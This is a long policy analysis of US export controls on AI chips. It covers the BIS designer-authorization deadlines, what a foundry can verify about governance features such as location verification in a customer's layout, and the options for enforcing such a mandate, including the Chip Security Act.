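Six days before the deadline, BIS moved it to 31 December 2026. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told S&P Global that allied designers could now continue without worrying that their status would expire. Others saw the extension as a sign that BIS had fallen behind. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include every major chip designer and manufacturer, was already asking Congress to give the agency more staff and supported a proposed $215 million budget increase.

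The November 2026 rule does not seem to have changed the timetable. National Law Review's account of its effects on designers mentions no new date and no additions to either list. BIS doesn't appear to have issued a later notice on either point, so in early December 2026 designers still had until the end of the month. In April, BIS estimated that the extension would lead to 75 more requests for its opinion and 20 more approved designers. It does not appear to have added any of those 20 to the published list yet.

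The rule's 180-day limit produces odd results because the period starts when a company submits its application, but from January 2027 the limit applies to every authorized designer, including those that applied months earlier. The table shows what happens if BIS has not decided on an application and follows the text literally.

| Application submitted | 180 days end | Authorized status after 31 December 2026 |
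|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2026 | 7 October 2026 | None |
| 1 September 2026 | 28 February 2027 | Two months |
| 31 December 2026 | 29 June 2027 | Six months |
| 1 March 2027 | 28 August 2027 | None until 1 March, then six months |

A designer that applied by the original April deadline would be worse off than one that applied on 31 December, which BIS probably did not intend. The summary of its April notice suggests a different reading, in which applications must arrive by 31 December and applicants then have 180 days. That reading would treat early applicants fairly but exclude anyone who applied in March 2027. A designer whose application has been pending since spring has good reason to ask BIS which reading applies.

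### Three designers

Cerebras, a listed American firm, builds each of its processors from most of a wafer. The current one has 4 trillion transistors by the company's count, more than 130 times the limit of 30 billion. It is certainly an AI chip, but because Cerebras is an approved designer, TSMC can send it to California without a licence and doesn't have to include it in a quarterly report. Approval does not help with later sales, so Cerebras would need a licence to ship a system to a Malaysian company in Kuala Lumpur, like any other exporter.

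Suppose a start-up in Hsinchu with no Chinese parent has designed a 5 nm AI accelerator. It is eligible to be authorized. It agrees to the reporting, and TSMC fills in the vetting form. The start-up uses a free email service, which is a "yes" on the form, so TSMC checks its company registration and records the result. The designer's status then doesn't trigger a licence requirement when TSMC ships the accelerators, and TSMC reports the quantity each quarter.

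If the start-up applies for approval on 31 December 2026, its authorized status lasts until 29 June 2027. Wafers take about three months to make, so it can safely order them only until about the end of March, unless BIS approves it first. If its status lapsed, TSMC would need a licence to ship the accelerators anywhere. The start-up's smaller chips would be less affected, because designers from Taiwan can still use the transistor test.

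An Israeli start-up with the same accelerator can't be authorized, as Holland & Knight noted. It can apply for approval, and the committee should give it some credit because Israel's export law follows the Wassenaar control lists. But it has no interim status, so until BIS decides, TSMC needs a licence for each shipment of the accelerator, even to an Israeli data centre. The licence exception for chip manufacturing doesn't help, because it also depends on the designer's status.

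If the start-up also makes a smaller chip, such as a driver-assistance processor with 12 billion transistors, TSMC may need a licence for that too. Before November, the chip could have passed the transistor test. Descriptions of the new rule differ on whether it still can, but *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) supports the stricter reading, that it cannot. Its account of the rule's preamble names the whole of Country Group D:4, which includes Israel, and mentions no exemption for countries with better standing.

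The same article cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had put several shipments to Chinese and non-Chinese designers on hold while it checked them against the new rule. TSMC has not confirmed this. An unnamed source told Nikkei that the delays would hit start-ups in many Asian countries. The easiest option for a small company there may be to sell itself to a listed firm or have one, such as Broadcom, take over the design. Either step would give the companies on the first list control of even more of the industry's AI chips.

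### What a listing vouches for

BIS wants approved designers to be companies that are "likely to accurately report" how their chips should be classified. A listing therefore reflects a company's record and its honesty about performance. None of the published criteria concerns governance features, so a designer could remove the hardware root of trust from its next AI processor and stay on the list.

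The committee already considers whether an applicant can guard against the "misuse and diversion of computing resources", and a designer whose chips can prove their location is better placed to do that. The factors in the regulation are only examples, so the committee could already count location verification in an applicant's favour. But it does not publish its reasoning, so other designers would not know the feature had helped. Designers also would not know what to build, because "location verification" could mean anything from a firmware update to a tamper-resistant circuit.

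To make a governance feature a condition of approval, BIS would have to add a clause to the eligibility rule requiring that any 3A090.a chips an applicant designs contain a defined feature. Because the clause would cover only 3A090.a chips, it would not affect Boeing and Block unless they began designing AI processors. The application already asks for each chip's technical parameters, and BIS could add a description of the feature and test results from an independent laboratory. The existing certificate would need no new wording, since applicants already promise to comply with the whole section. A designer that later dropped the feature would have to report a material change, and the government could suspend its listing.

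The condition would also have to apply to companies that are already approved. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design the great majority of AI chips, and all four were on the first list of 33 approved designers. A rule that applied only to new applicants would not cover their chips, so BIS would have to require all 33 companies to certify their chips by a fixed date.

BIS would need to add the same condition to the criteria for authorized designers, which are in a different part of the regulations, and add a question about the feature to the foundry's quarterly report. Otherwise a designer in Taiwan or Europe could have AI chips made without the feature for 180 days after applying.

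## What a foundry can and cannot verify in a customer's design

If approval depended on a governance feature, BIS would be relying on the designer's statement that its chips contain one. The foundry is the only other company that handles nearly every advanced AI chip, so a government seeking an independent check would probably turn to it first. A foundry could learn much more from a customer's layout file than its usual checks require. But a feature such as location verification also depends on firmware and keys, which the file doesn't contain.

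### What the layout file contains

GDSII, the older of the two common formats for chip layouts, dates from the 1970s. A GDSII file is essentially a list of polygons, each with coordinates and a layer number. One number stands for the areas of silicon that will conduct, another for transistor gates and another for the lowest level of wiring. The file stores a repeated shape, such as a memory cell, once and lists every place it goes. OASIS, the newer format, holds the same information in less space.

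The layout file has no source code and doesn't have to state what any block is for. It can include names for shapes and labels for wires, but the foundry doesn't need them to make the chip, so a cautious designer can replace them with meaningless ones. The file also omits the clock speed, because the designer sets it after testing finished chips. It does contain any machine code stored in read-only memory whose contents are fixed by the masks. Many chips keep their first start-up instructions there, and a foundry could in principle read them.

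Software that can count the transistors in a layout can also work out which gates they form and produce a netlist, a list of the gates and the connections between them. Most digital logic consists of standard cells, small ready-made layouts for a single gate or a one-bit store, and the foundry often supplied the cell library. *Target Circuit Matching in Large-Scale Netlists using GNN-Based Region Prediction* (2025) cites a 2020 tool, ReGDS, that turns a GDSII file into a netlist.

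This gives a foundry a large advantage over anyone who starts from a finished chip. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, which means reconstructing a circuit's design from a chip or an intermediate file. Getting a netlist from a chip takes five stages: preparing the sample, imaging it, joining the images, recognising the features in them and extracting the netlist. A foundry can skip the first four. The review also criticises almost all methods for interpreting netlists for assuming a netlist without errors, which is unrealistic when it comes from microscope images. The assumption is close to true for a foundry working from its customer's own file.

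A netlist is much harder to understand than the code behind it. Engineers write that code at the register-transfer level (RTL), where adding two 32-bit numbers takes one line. Design software then converts that line into hundreds of gates in the netlist. Liu and Yu (2026) explain in *RTLREX* that this conversion keeps the function but can obscure the arithmetic and control structure. One netlist can also correspond to several equivalent versions of the source code.

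### What the standard checks establish

One of the two main checks a layout must pass before anyone makes masks is the design-rule check, which measures its shapes. Each node has thousands of rules, which set limits such as the narrowest wire the process can print, the smallest gap between two wires and the amount of metal each area needs so that polishing leaves it flat. Breaking a rule may leave some chips with a short circuit or a broken wire. The check doesn't test what the circuit does, so a layout full of meaningless gates would pass if its shapes followed the rules.

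A layout-versus-schematic check extracts the transistors and connections from the shapes in a layout, then tries to match them one by one with those in a reference netlist. It reports any difference, such as a missing wire or a transistor of the wrong size. Engineers use the check to catch mistakes made while drawing the layout.

The designer supplies the netlist against which the layout is checked. If a designer omits the protected key store from an AI processor to save money, the block is missing from both the netlist and the layout, so the two match and the check finds no error. The foundry may not see the netlist at all, because designers usually run the check themselves with the foundry's rule files and send it the result.

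If someone other than the customer supplied a trusted netlist of the key store, a foundry could use the same software to compare the relevant part of the layout with it, but no rule or standard yet provides such a netlist.

Tests on the finished wafer are no better at finding a missing feature. For most digital logic, the tester shifts a pattern of ones and zeros into the chip's storage elements, runs the circuit briefly and compares the result with the expected one. Design software calculates the expected result from the designer's netlist, so a die that produces that result passes even if the designer left the feature out of the netlist.

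### What BIS thinks a foundry can measure

The Bureau of Industry and Security based its due diligence rule on the node and the number of transistors because, it said, contracts may bar a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file. It said these obstacles remain even when the foundry keeps the wafer through packaging and testing. The bureau described the contract restrictions as its understanding and did not say how common they are, and foundry contracts are rarely public.

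A chip's transistor count depends on whether it includes "dummy" transistors, which only keep the surface uniform so that etching and polishing work evenly. The rule didn't say whether to count them, so the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked BIS to exclude them. The association also pointed out that only the company assembling the package can confirm the total. If that company has to sign before the dies arrive, it can only describe the package it plans to make.

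Performance should be one of the easier properties to read from a layout, because the circuits that provide it take up much of the die. Nvidia's H100 performs 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second at roughly 1.8 billion clock cycles a second, so it needs about 550,000 circuits that each complete one multiply-accumulate per cycle. These circuits form large repeating arrays. A foundry could count them, but it would also need to know the clock speed and how many blocks the designer will leave switched on.

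A security block appears only once or a few times on a chip. As a rough guess, a block with its own small processor might need about a million transistors, or one in 80,000 of the H100's. If BIS considers a chip's performance hard to judge from its design file, a block that small will be even harder to identify, unless the inspector knows exactly what to look for.

### Five questions about location verification

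An inspector must answer several questions to verify a governance feature, and most of the evidence is not in the layout file. The table applies these questions to location verification, in which a chip signs a reply to a message and a distant server measures how long the reply takes.

| Question | Evidence needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Are a signing circuit and a key store in the layout? | A netlist from the layout file, and a reference for each block | The foundry, if its contract allows the analysis and someone supplies the references |
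| Are they wired to each other and to the parts they should control? | A trace of every connection into and out of them, including test circuits | The foundry for wires on the die; the packaging company for the rest |
| Do they work? | A specification, then a proof, a simulation or a test of a running chip with its firmware | The designer, or a laboratory that has the chip and its firmware |
| Is the check switched on? | The fuse settings and firmware of each chip | The designer; whoever tests the chip may see the fuse settings |
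| Do the keys belong to the right party? | A certificate for each chip, and records of how its key was made and stored | The designer and the site that installs the keys |

### Finding the block

A foundry can most easily find a governance block in a customer's design if every designer receives the block as finished layout, as many already do with memory and interface circuits. The block then has the same polygons in every chip made on a given process, so software can look for an exact match. Foundries already run similar searches for patterns that print badly.

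Finding a governance block in a design is much harder if designers receive the block as source code. Each designer's software then selects its own gates and mixes them with neighbouring logic, so two correct copies may have no large pattern in common. To handle this, reverse engineers divide the netlist into groups of closely connected gates and compare each group with a library of known circuits. *CRESS* (2026) lists this as a common method and describes the whole process as exploratory, with no fixed order of steps.

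Karadağ and colleagues note that an exact search for one circuit inside another takes too much computation on large designs, so researchers have turned to approximate methods, many of which use neural networks. *Target Circuit Matching*, for example, uses a neural network to predict which region of a large netlist contains a given circuit.

Some security circuits have a recognisable structure. The review cites work by Leander and colleagues that detects block ciphers, a common type of encryption, from their regular design. But circuits that sign a location reply usually rely on public-key cryptography, which needs multipliers for very long numbers. An AI processor already contains hundreds of thousands of multipliers for much shorter numbers, so a search for multipliers alone would produce many false matches.

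For small circuits, language models can now do the harder task of recovering readable source code from a netlist. Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu tested this in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026), using public and newly written circuits with every name removed from the netlists. Their program cut each netlist into pieces, each containing all the logic for a group of related storage elements. Agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1-sol rewrote each piece as compact code, and a separate program had to prove that the code behaved exactly like the gates.

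A gate-by-gate copy would pass the proof, so to count as a success, the code also had to contain at least 60% fewer basic logic operators than the netlist. By this standard, the agents recovered the design in 17 of 21 model-circuit pairings, compared with 6 of 21 when a model received the whole netlist at once. With the cheapest model, the median run cost less than a dollar.

The largest circuit that the final version recovered had 4,909 gates, and it recovered that circuit in one run out of four. An earlier version recovered a 20,794-gate part of an old Intel processor in one run out of two. At about five transistors per gate, that is roughly 100,000 transistors, and the H100 has 800,000 times as many. Each test circuit also ran on a single clock, whereas large processors use many.

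This difference in scale hinders finding a governance block more than reading it. A circuit that computes SHA-256 fingerprints, which a root of trust might use, can fit into 10,000 to 20,000 gates, so a foundry that had already isolated such a block might be able to reconstruct it with these methods.

However, one of the failures was a DES cipher with 3,375 gates, the largest circuit in the main comparison. Sonnet failed on it in all three runs. Its best attempt was provably correct but too close to the original gates to count as readable. But a foundry looking for a known cipher wouldn't need readable code. It could compare the gates with a reference and use a program to prove that the two behave alike.

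The methods that match circuits to a library may not work on a full-size AI processor. According to Karadağ and colleagues, researchers have tested some of them only on netlists that design software had not optimised or that contained only arithmetic circuits, so a real design could produce false detections or take too long to search. Size is also a problem for detecting hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a design. *ADVERSARIAL* (2026) aims to detect them at scale with and-inverter graphs, which represent a circuit using only AND gates and inverters. Detecting a Trojan is harder than finding a required block because nobody knows in advance what the Trojan looks like.

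A designer could also include a complete signing circuit with no useful connections. A search of the design would find the circuit, even though it would do nothing.

### Following the wires

Suppose the foundry finds a signing circuit and a bank of fuses in an AI processor. For location verification, the private key must travel only from the fuses to the signing circuit. The signing circuit must also be able to receive messages from outside the chip and send replies. If a failed check is supposed to stop the chip, the security block must connect to the processor's clock or power supply.

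Software can follow all these wires through the extracted netlist. It needs to find only one path to show that two parts are connected, but to show that the key cannot leak, it has to examine every path out of the fuse bank, including those through the test circuits that reach almost every storage element on the chip. Another fuse often controls whether such a test path is open, so the layout may show only that the key is safe if the designer blows that fuse and readable otherwise.

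Fuse banks are also hard to tell apart by layout, because the same design can hold a signing key, a serial number or a list of faulty blocks, depending on what is written to it later.

Researchers are looking for ways to infer a designer's intentions without reading all the logic. *Reversing the Clock* (2026) describes a method that strips a chip layer by layer, rebuilds its layout and netlist, and studies the structure and timing of the network that distributes the clock signal. A foundry already has the layout, so it could start with the clock network, which would show which parts of the processor a lock could stop. But according to Karadağ and colleagues, real designs often tangle control and data circuits in one large set of feedback loops, which defeats several methods of finding the control logic.

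Some of the wires may not be on the die. In the lease design by Rajaraman and colleagues, the cryptographic engine and the lock are elsewhere in the package. The processor's layout would contain only the connection points on its side, so the foundry could not tell what will be attached to them. The packaging company's assembly drawings show what is attached, but not what happens inside each die.

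### Testing whether the feature works

A foundry that has found the blocks and traced the wires still needs a specification to judge whether the circuit does its job. With a specification, the foundry could try to prove that the circuit meets it or simulate the circuit's response to a test message. Proofs are practical for small blocks. In experiments by Efe and colleagues, the final proofs for a whole design took 2 seconds in a typical run and 251 seconds at most, though the designs were tiny compared with AI chips.

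A location check must also be fast or take a predictable time. Each millisecond the chip spends preparing its signature can add up to 100 kilometres to its possible distance from the server, unless the verifier knows how much time to subtract. Besides the signing circuit, the delay depends on the clock speed and the firmware, which are not in the layout file.

The most convincing way to test a security block is to send messages to a working chip and check the replies. Designers already prototype new blocks on multi-project wafers, which let several customers share the cost of a production run. Each design usually yields a few hundred dies, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. The foundry makes these dies but normally has no firmware to run on them, so it would need the designer's help to do this test.

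The Bureau of Industry and Security chose laboratory tests over foundry inspection in a related case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case licences for some AI chips going to China, and requires an independent third party to test their performance. A laboratory could also test location verification on finished chips, but the results would only show how the sampled chips behaved with the firmware installed at the time.

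### Settings and keys

A foundry may learn little from a chip's silicon about whether a feature is in use. Avellar and Grunewald report a working location check on the H100, which Nvidia designed before anyone required such a check. The chip already had a signing key and a root of trust for other purposes. A foundry inspecting the H100's layout would find the same circuits whether or not a particular chip was running the location firmware.

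A designer could also switch off a governance block after manufacture by blowing fuses, just as Nvidia may make the H20 by switching off parts of an H100 die. A foundry that tests its own wafers might see which fuses the test programme blows, but it would need the designer to explain what each one does. If a test contractor or packaging company blows the fuses, the foundry doesn't see which ones.

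The designer can also change the settings after sale. According to CNAS, some firms already sell operating licences that let them deactivate certain chip features remotely. A designer that can do this could activate a location check after the chip leaves the factory, or remove the check with a signed update. Evidence from the production line may therefore be out of date by the time a smuggler buys the chip.

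The foundry has the least visibility into the keys. If a chip is running, anyone with the designer's root certificate can check that the chip's certificate leads back to it. This confirms who certified the chip, but an employee at the provisioning site could have copied its private key onto another chip.

To guard against this, an inspector would have to examine how the site generates, writes and records keys. A chip that generates its own key and never releases it would be safer, and the layout could show that it has the circuits to do so. The inspector would still need to know that the certificate authority certified the key those circuits generated, rather than one generated outside the chip. At a plant where the foundry runs the testers, its staff may work in the same building as the provisioning equipment but have no access to the keys, because the designer controls who may issue an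 identity.

### Comparing a finished chip with its layout

All the checks on the layout assume that the foundry makes what the file shows. A government that doubted this, or suspected that a designer had ordered a second version without the feature, would have to compare finished chips with the approved file.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Endres Puschner and colleagues compared four chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm, with their design files. They could not alter the finished chips, so one team member changed the files in 40 places to create small mismatches. Without knowing what had changed, the others stripped the chips, took several thousand electron microscope images of the lowest layers, and used software to compare each standard cell with the file.

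In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, researchers found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28 nm chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. The software also flagged about 500 unaltered cells among more than 1.5 million. The team expects better results from a clean room and microscopes made for chip imaging, and a foundry has both.

False alarms would be a serious burden in checking an AI processor. At a rate of one per 3,000 cells, a chip with a billion logic cells would produce about 330,000 of them, and the finer structures of new nodes would probably raise the rate. Because the images covered only the lowest layers, the method would also probably miss a change confined to the wiring above them, such as a cut connection between the key store and the signing circuit.

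Little published research covers the nodes at which foundries make AI chips. Most of the studies reviewed by Karadağ and colleagues that disclose a node examine chips between 180 and 28 nm. Only four cover chips with fin-shaped transistors, which TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm processes use, and none covers the newer transistors of the 2 nm generation. The review also found that outsiders could reproduce the main results of only seven of the 187 papers. Government laboratories and commercial firms may be further ahead, since TechInsights identified TSMC's 7 nm process in a Huawei chip. But recognising a process from the dimensions of its transistors is much easier than checking billions of cells.

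Inspecting a chip this way also destroys it. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), which covers protected areas inside processors, therefore suggests that imaging must be combined with sampling, so that inspectors destroy some chips and rely on the rest. If one chip in a hundred lacked a feature, inspectors would have to examine 299 chips chosen at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one without it, because the chance that all 299 had the feature would be 0.99^299, or about 5%.

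Inspectors might need to check the circuits on only a few dies from each set of masks, because all dies made from one set have the same pattern. They would have to choose the dies themselves and know how many mask sets exist, which the foundry knows. Sampling helps less with settings and keys, which can differ on every chip.

X-rays could image a chip without destroying it, but the equipment isn't good enough yet for routine use. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports that the industry has no good way to do fast, non-destructive imaging at resolutions below 500 nanometres in its own laboratories. The finest wires on a 5 nm chip repeat about every 30 nanometres. Physicists have taken much sharper X-ray images, but they used large particle accelerators and imaged tiny samples.

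### How designers hide function from foundries

Designers worry about competitors that use the same foundry, and sometimes about the foundry itself. Intel sells its own AI accelerators, and Samsung designs its own phone processors. A foundry employee who understood a customer's unreleased chip could pass on valuable information. Confidentiality clauses are the simplest protection, and a rule requiring foundries to analyse designs would have to override them.

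Removing names from the layout file takes almost no effort and makes the netlist harder to read, and designers can also rearrange the gates without changing what the circuit does. Neither step would protect a small circuit well. Efe and colleagues tried five such rearrangements on three circuits, and the agents still recovered 35 of 39.

Other techniques withhold information the foundry would need to understand the chip. In split manufacturing, one factory makes the transistors and the lowest wiring, and another adds the upper wiring layers, so the first factory sees gates without most of their connections. Half-finished wafers must then move between companies with compatible equipment, which is a large obstacle at the newest nodes.

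Camouflaging gives cells with different functions the same appearance under a microscope. It mainly protects against competitors who take finished chips apart, not against the foundry, which normally receives the true shape of every layer. Efe and colleagues simulated a stronger version by putting false labels on each type of cell in a circuit of only 43 gates. After random tests, an attacker who knew how the defender had prepared the circuit still had 379 possible interpretations of it. A foundry that had supplied the cell library would not face this problem.

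Logic locking is aimed more directly at the foundry. The designer adds gates that combine ordinary signals with the bits of a secret key, and installs the key after manufacture. A typical key gate passes a signal unchanged if its key bit is right and inverts it if the bit is wrong. Without the key, the foundry can manufacture the chip but can't produce a working copy or be sure what the chip does. A 16-bit key has 65,536 possible values, and each one may turn the same layout into a different circuit.

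Efe and colleagues locked three small circuits with 8-bit and 16-bit keys. In eight runs, AI agents produced correct code for the locked circuit each time but never recovered the original design. The researchers then asked the models to guess the keys from the netlist or from the code the agents had produced. GPT-6.1-sol was right in 69 of 120 answers, and the Claude models in 6 of 150. The researchers could check these guesses against the original designs, but an attacker would need those designs or a working chip. A foundry might buy an unlocked chip and test its guess, but only once the chips were on sale.

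Designers rarely disclose whether they lock their chips, so it isn't clear how common locking is in AI processors. If a government required foundries to confirm what a circuit does before shipping it, a designer that used locking would have to give its key to the foundry, the company the lock is meant to protect it from.

Firmware hides function more effectively than any of these techniques, and every large AI processor depends on it. These chips contain small control processors that manage power, memory and security, and the designer's code determines what each one does. A control processor that answers location checks can have the same layout as one that adjusts the cooling fans, so the foundry could reconstruct every gate correctly and still not know which job the processor will have.

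## Ways to make foundries enforce a feature mandate

A foundry can't tell from a layout file whether a chip's location check works, so a mandate would have to give it something simpler to verify. The foundry could collect a signed statement from the designer, compare the file with one that a laboratory has approved, look for a circuit block whose shape it already knows, or write a key into the chip that the chip needs in order to run. No government has adopted any of these methods for governance features, but each has precedents in the chip industry.

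### A signed statement from the designer

The cheapest method copies the datasheet system in the due diligence rule. BIS would define the feature in a regulation. An officer of the designer would sign a statement that a named chip and revision contains the feature and that its firmware turns the feature on. The designer would send TSMC the statement with the layout file. TSMC's staff would check that the signatory can bind the designer and that the name and revision match the order. If either check failed, TSMC would refuse to make the masks.

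American export law applies when goods or technology move, so TSMC's legal duty would probably arise only when finished wafers left the plant. In practice, though, a foundry would ask for the statement at tape-out, to avoid spending three months on wafers it can't ship.

This method puts the liability on the company that writes the firmware and controls the keys. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export control statute, a wilful violation can bring a fine of $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. Nvidia and AMD would have little to gain from lying about a feature that any customer could test.

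A front company would sign whatever statement the foundry asked for, as Sophgo may have done about its chip's performance. BIS could reduce this risk by accepting statements only from approved and authorized designers, since other designers' AI chips need a licence anyway. It would also have to make designers promise to keep the feature in place, because a later firmware update could remove it. Only tests on chips bought in the market would reveal such a removal.

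Legally, this method requires new wording in the foundry licence requirement and in the criteria for approved and authorized designers. It doesn't require overriding any confidentiality clause, because the foundry never analyses the design.

### A certificate tied to the layout file

An independent laboratory could examine the design before the foundry sees it. The designer would give the laboratory the source code, netlist, layout file, firmware and some prototype chips. The laboratory's engineers would find the security block in the source code and use standard design software to prove that the netlist behaves like the code and that the layout matches the netlist. They would then run the firmware on a prototype and try to defeat the check.

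If the chip passed, the laboratory would calculate a cryptographic hash of the layout file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. Nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. The laboratory would sign a certificate containing the hash and the chip's name. When the foundry received the order, it would calculate the file's hash itself and compare it with the one in the certificate. Hashing a one-terabyte file at a gigabyte a second would take about 17 minutes, and the foundry would learn nothing new about the customer's design.

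Comparing hashes is complicated because a hash covers the bytes of a file, not the shapes they describe. GDSII files record when each cell last changed, so saving the same layout twice can produce two different hashes. Foundries also have legitimate reasons to alter a layout after they receive it. They add dummy shapes and distort the mask patterns so that the printed shapes come out right. The certificate can therefore cover only the file the designer submits, and inspectors would have to trust the foundry for everything after that.

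Late corrections are a bigger practical problem. Designers often find faults in the last weeks before tape-out, or in the first samples, and each fix changes the hash. If the laboratory had to re-examine the whole chip after every fix, certification could delay a product by months. The laboratory could instead hash each major block separately and re-examine only those that changed, together with the wires between them and the security block.

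The chips in bank cards and passports provide a precedent. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, laboratories attack these chips with probes and lasers, and evaluators inspect the sites where companies design and make them. Certification commonly takes many months, even though the chips measure only a few square millimetres and exist mainly for security. A laboratory could not examine a whole AI processor as closely, so it would have to concentrate on the security block and its connections.

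The Open Compute Project runs a programme in which approved reviewers examine a device's firmware and sign a short report containing the firmware's hash. A data-centre operator can check that hash against the firmware on its own machines. A governance certificate would need two hashes, one for the foundry to check and one for whoever inspects the chip later.

The laboratory would hold the complete designs of competing companies, so it would be an obvious target for spies. Designers would also choose and pay the laboratory, as they do under Common Criteria, which would give it a reason to be lenient. BIS would need to accredit the laboratories and write the standard they test against. It would also need to decide who may work there, because showing an AI chip's design to a foreign engineer can count as an export. BIS already requires independent performance tests for some AI chips bound for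 China.

### A standard block with a fixed layout

The foundry could check more itself if every designer used the same security block. The nearest thing to a common block is Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced through the Open Compute Project in 2022. Caliptra contains a small processor, read-only start-up code, and circuits for hashing and signing. When the chip powers on, Caliptra derives a key pair for remote attestation from a secret stored in the chip's fuses. At the factory, it outputs only the public half of its identity key, which the designer's certificate authority certifies.

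This would suit a governance feature because a test technician never handles the private key. But Caliptra supplies only identity and attestation. It does not measure a chip's location or have a connection that would stop the processor after a failed check, so a mandate would have to specify those parts separately.

Caliptra also comes as source code, so a foundry could recognise it by its shape only if somebody produced a fixed layout for each process. Covering TSMC's 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm generations, Samsung's 2 nm process, and Intel's 18A and 14A would take at least six versions. Somebody would have to pay for these versions and for the test chip each one would need.

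Once the layouts exist, the foundry may not have to search for them. Designers often don't receive the inner shapes of the memory and logic cells that a foundry supplies. They place an empty outline with marked connection points, and the foundry fills in the real shapes before it makes the masks. If the foundry supplied the security block the same way, the designer could not alter its inside, and the foundry would know the block was there because it had inserted it.

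Foundries also track the use of design blocks that other companies own, so that the owners can collect royalties. The owner typically embeds a text label in the block's layout, and the foundry counts the wafers made from design files that contain the label. A label alone would be too weak to enforce a mandate, because a designer could copy it and leave out the block.

The designer would still wire the block to the rest of the chip, and could connect it to nothing useful. To catch this, the foundry would have to trace the wires from a short list of connection points, which is much easier than searching a whole processor but still requires it to analyse part of a customer's design. BIS would have to write a rule that permits this despite confidentiality clauses, adopt one block as the standard, and settle who is liable if the block is faulty.

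A fault in a mandatory standard block would affect every chip that contains it, which could expose several designers' products at once. It might also be impossible to fix in chips already sold. In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the read-only start-up code of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in Nintendo's Switch console. Nobody could patch the consoles already sold, so the flaw could be fixed only in new chips.

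Foreign buyers may also distrust a block that the US government has chosen. In 1993 the government promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones whose keys federal agencies would hold in escrow. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed how a user could keep the encryption but bypass the escrow, and the chip never sold widely. Open source code would reduce some of that distrust because anyone can read it, but buyers would still have to trust that the silicon matched the code.

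### A key that the chip needs to start

The last method uses the test stage, when a tester connects to each chip individually. Each chip would come off the wafer line locked and run only after the tester wrote in an activation record signed by a trusted authority.

In 2008 Jarrod Roy, Farinaz Koushanfar and Igor Markov described EPIC, a scheme meant to stop a foundry from secretly making and selling extra copies of a customer's chip. Each chip generates its own pair of keys when it first powers on, and the foundry sends the public key to the designer. The designer encrypts an unlocking code so that only that chip can read it, signs the message and returns it. Any extra chips the foundry makes stay locked unless the designer sends codes for them.

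In a governance version, a government agency or a body it trusted would sign the activation records, perhaps jointly with the designer. The foundry or packaging company would send it each chip's public key and serial number. The authority would then have a register of every working chip from its first day, which it could check against the foundry's reported output. If a foundry reported 1,000 wafers with about 60 dies each, the register should never contain more than about 60,000 chips from those wafers, and the authority could estimate the expected number from the foundry's test results.

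Activation ensures that each chip starts with a certified key and a register entry, which later location checks can use. It doesn't stop smuggling by itself, because a chip activated in Taiwan will also work in Shenzhen. A diverted chip would stop working only if the activation expired, which would make activation the operating licence that CNAS and others have proposed.

The lock is also part of the customer's design, and the customer could leave a way around it, such as a debugging mode that skips the signature check. A regulator would still need a certificate or a standard block to know that the lock works. Engineers need some unlocked chips to debug a new product, and those would have to be counted and destroyed. An outage at the signing authority could stop the test line.

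This method is the most legally demanding of the four. BIS would have to impose duties on packaging companies and test contractors in several countries as well as on foundries, set up or appoint the signing authority, and decide on what grounds that authority could refuse to sign.

A mandate could combine these methods. For the four American designers that dominate the market, a signed statement backed by tests on purchased chips would probably achieve most of what the other methods could. For unfamiliar designers, the foundry could insert a block and activate it at test, which would require much less trust in the designer.

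### What the Chip Security Act would require

The bill closest to becoming law, the Chip Security Act, takes none of these routes. Its House sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, proposed adding it to the annual defence bill in June 2026. His text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would direct the Commerce Department to require that AI chips sent to or moved within a foreign country be secured by a mechanism that can reliably show whether anyone has diverted them.

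The department may choose among several mechanisms, including audits at the customer's site, periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company that it still has all its chips, and software- or firmware-based location checks through a landmark server. *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, by Rocco for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the Act as requiring location verification, but audits alone would satisfy Huizenga's text.

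The text also says that nothing in it directs the department to apply the mechanism requirements to a company that fabricates chips, unless the company also designs them. TSMC would therefore be exempt, while Intel would have to meet the requirements for its own AI processors. The exemption avoids a practical problem, because a shipment of bare dies from TSMC to a packaging company in Taiwan counts as a transfer within a foreign country, and an unpackaged die can't respond to a location check.

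Further clauses state that the text does not direct the department to require physical changes to hardware for location checks, or any mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch. An activation lock at the factory would be hard to reconcile with that clause. The text does not cover central processors, network switches, chips not meant for data centres, or chips inside the United States.

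One provision does cover foundries. It would let the department keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and require anyone involved in design, manufacture or sale to supply information for it. A foundry might then have to report how many dies it made for a customer. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) classifies this requirement as a mandate on private companies, but estimates that they would already have the information and that the cost would stay below $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a significant mandate.

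The table gives the deadlines in the June text, with approximate dates if the president signs the defence bill in late December 2026.

| Step for the Commerce Department | Deadline | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Report on possible mechanisms, their costs and a recommended set | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rule, with the requirement in force | One year | December 2027 |
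| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years | December 2028 |
| Optional requirement for stronger mechanisms | Two years after that assessment | December 2030 |

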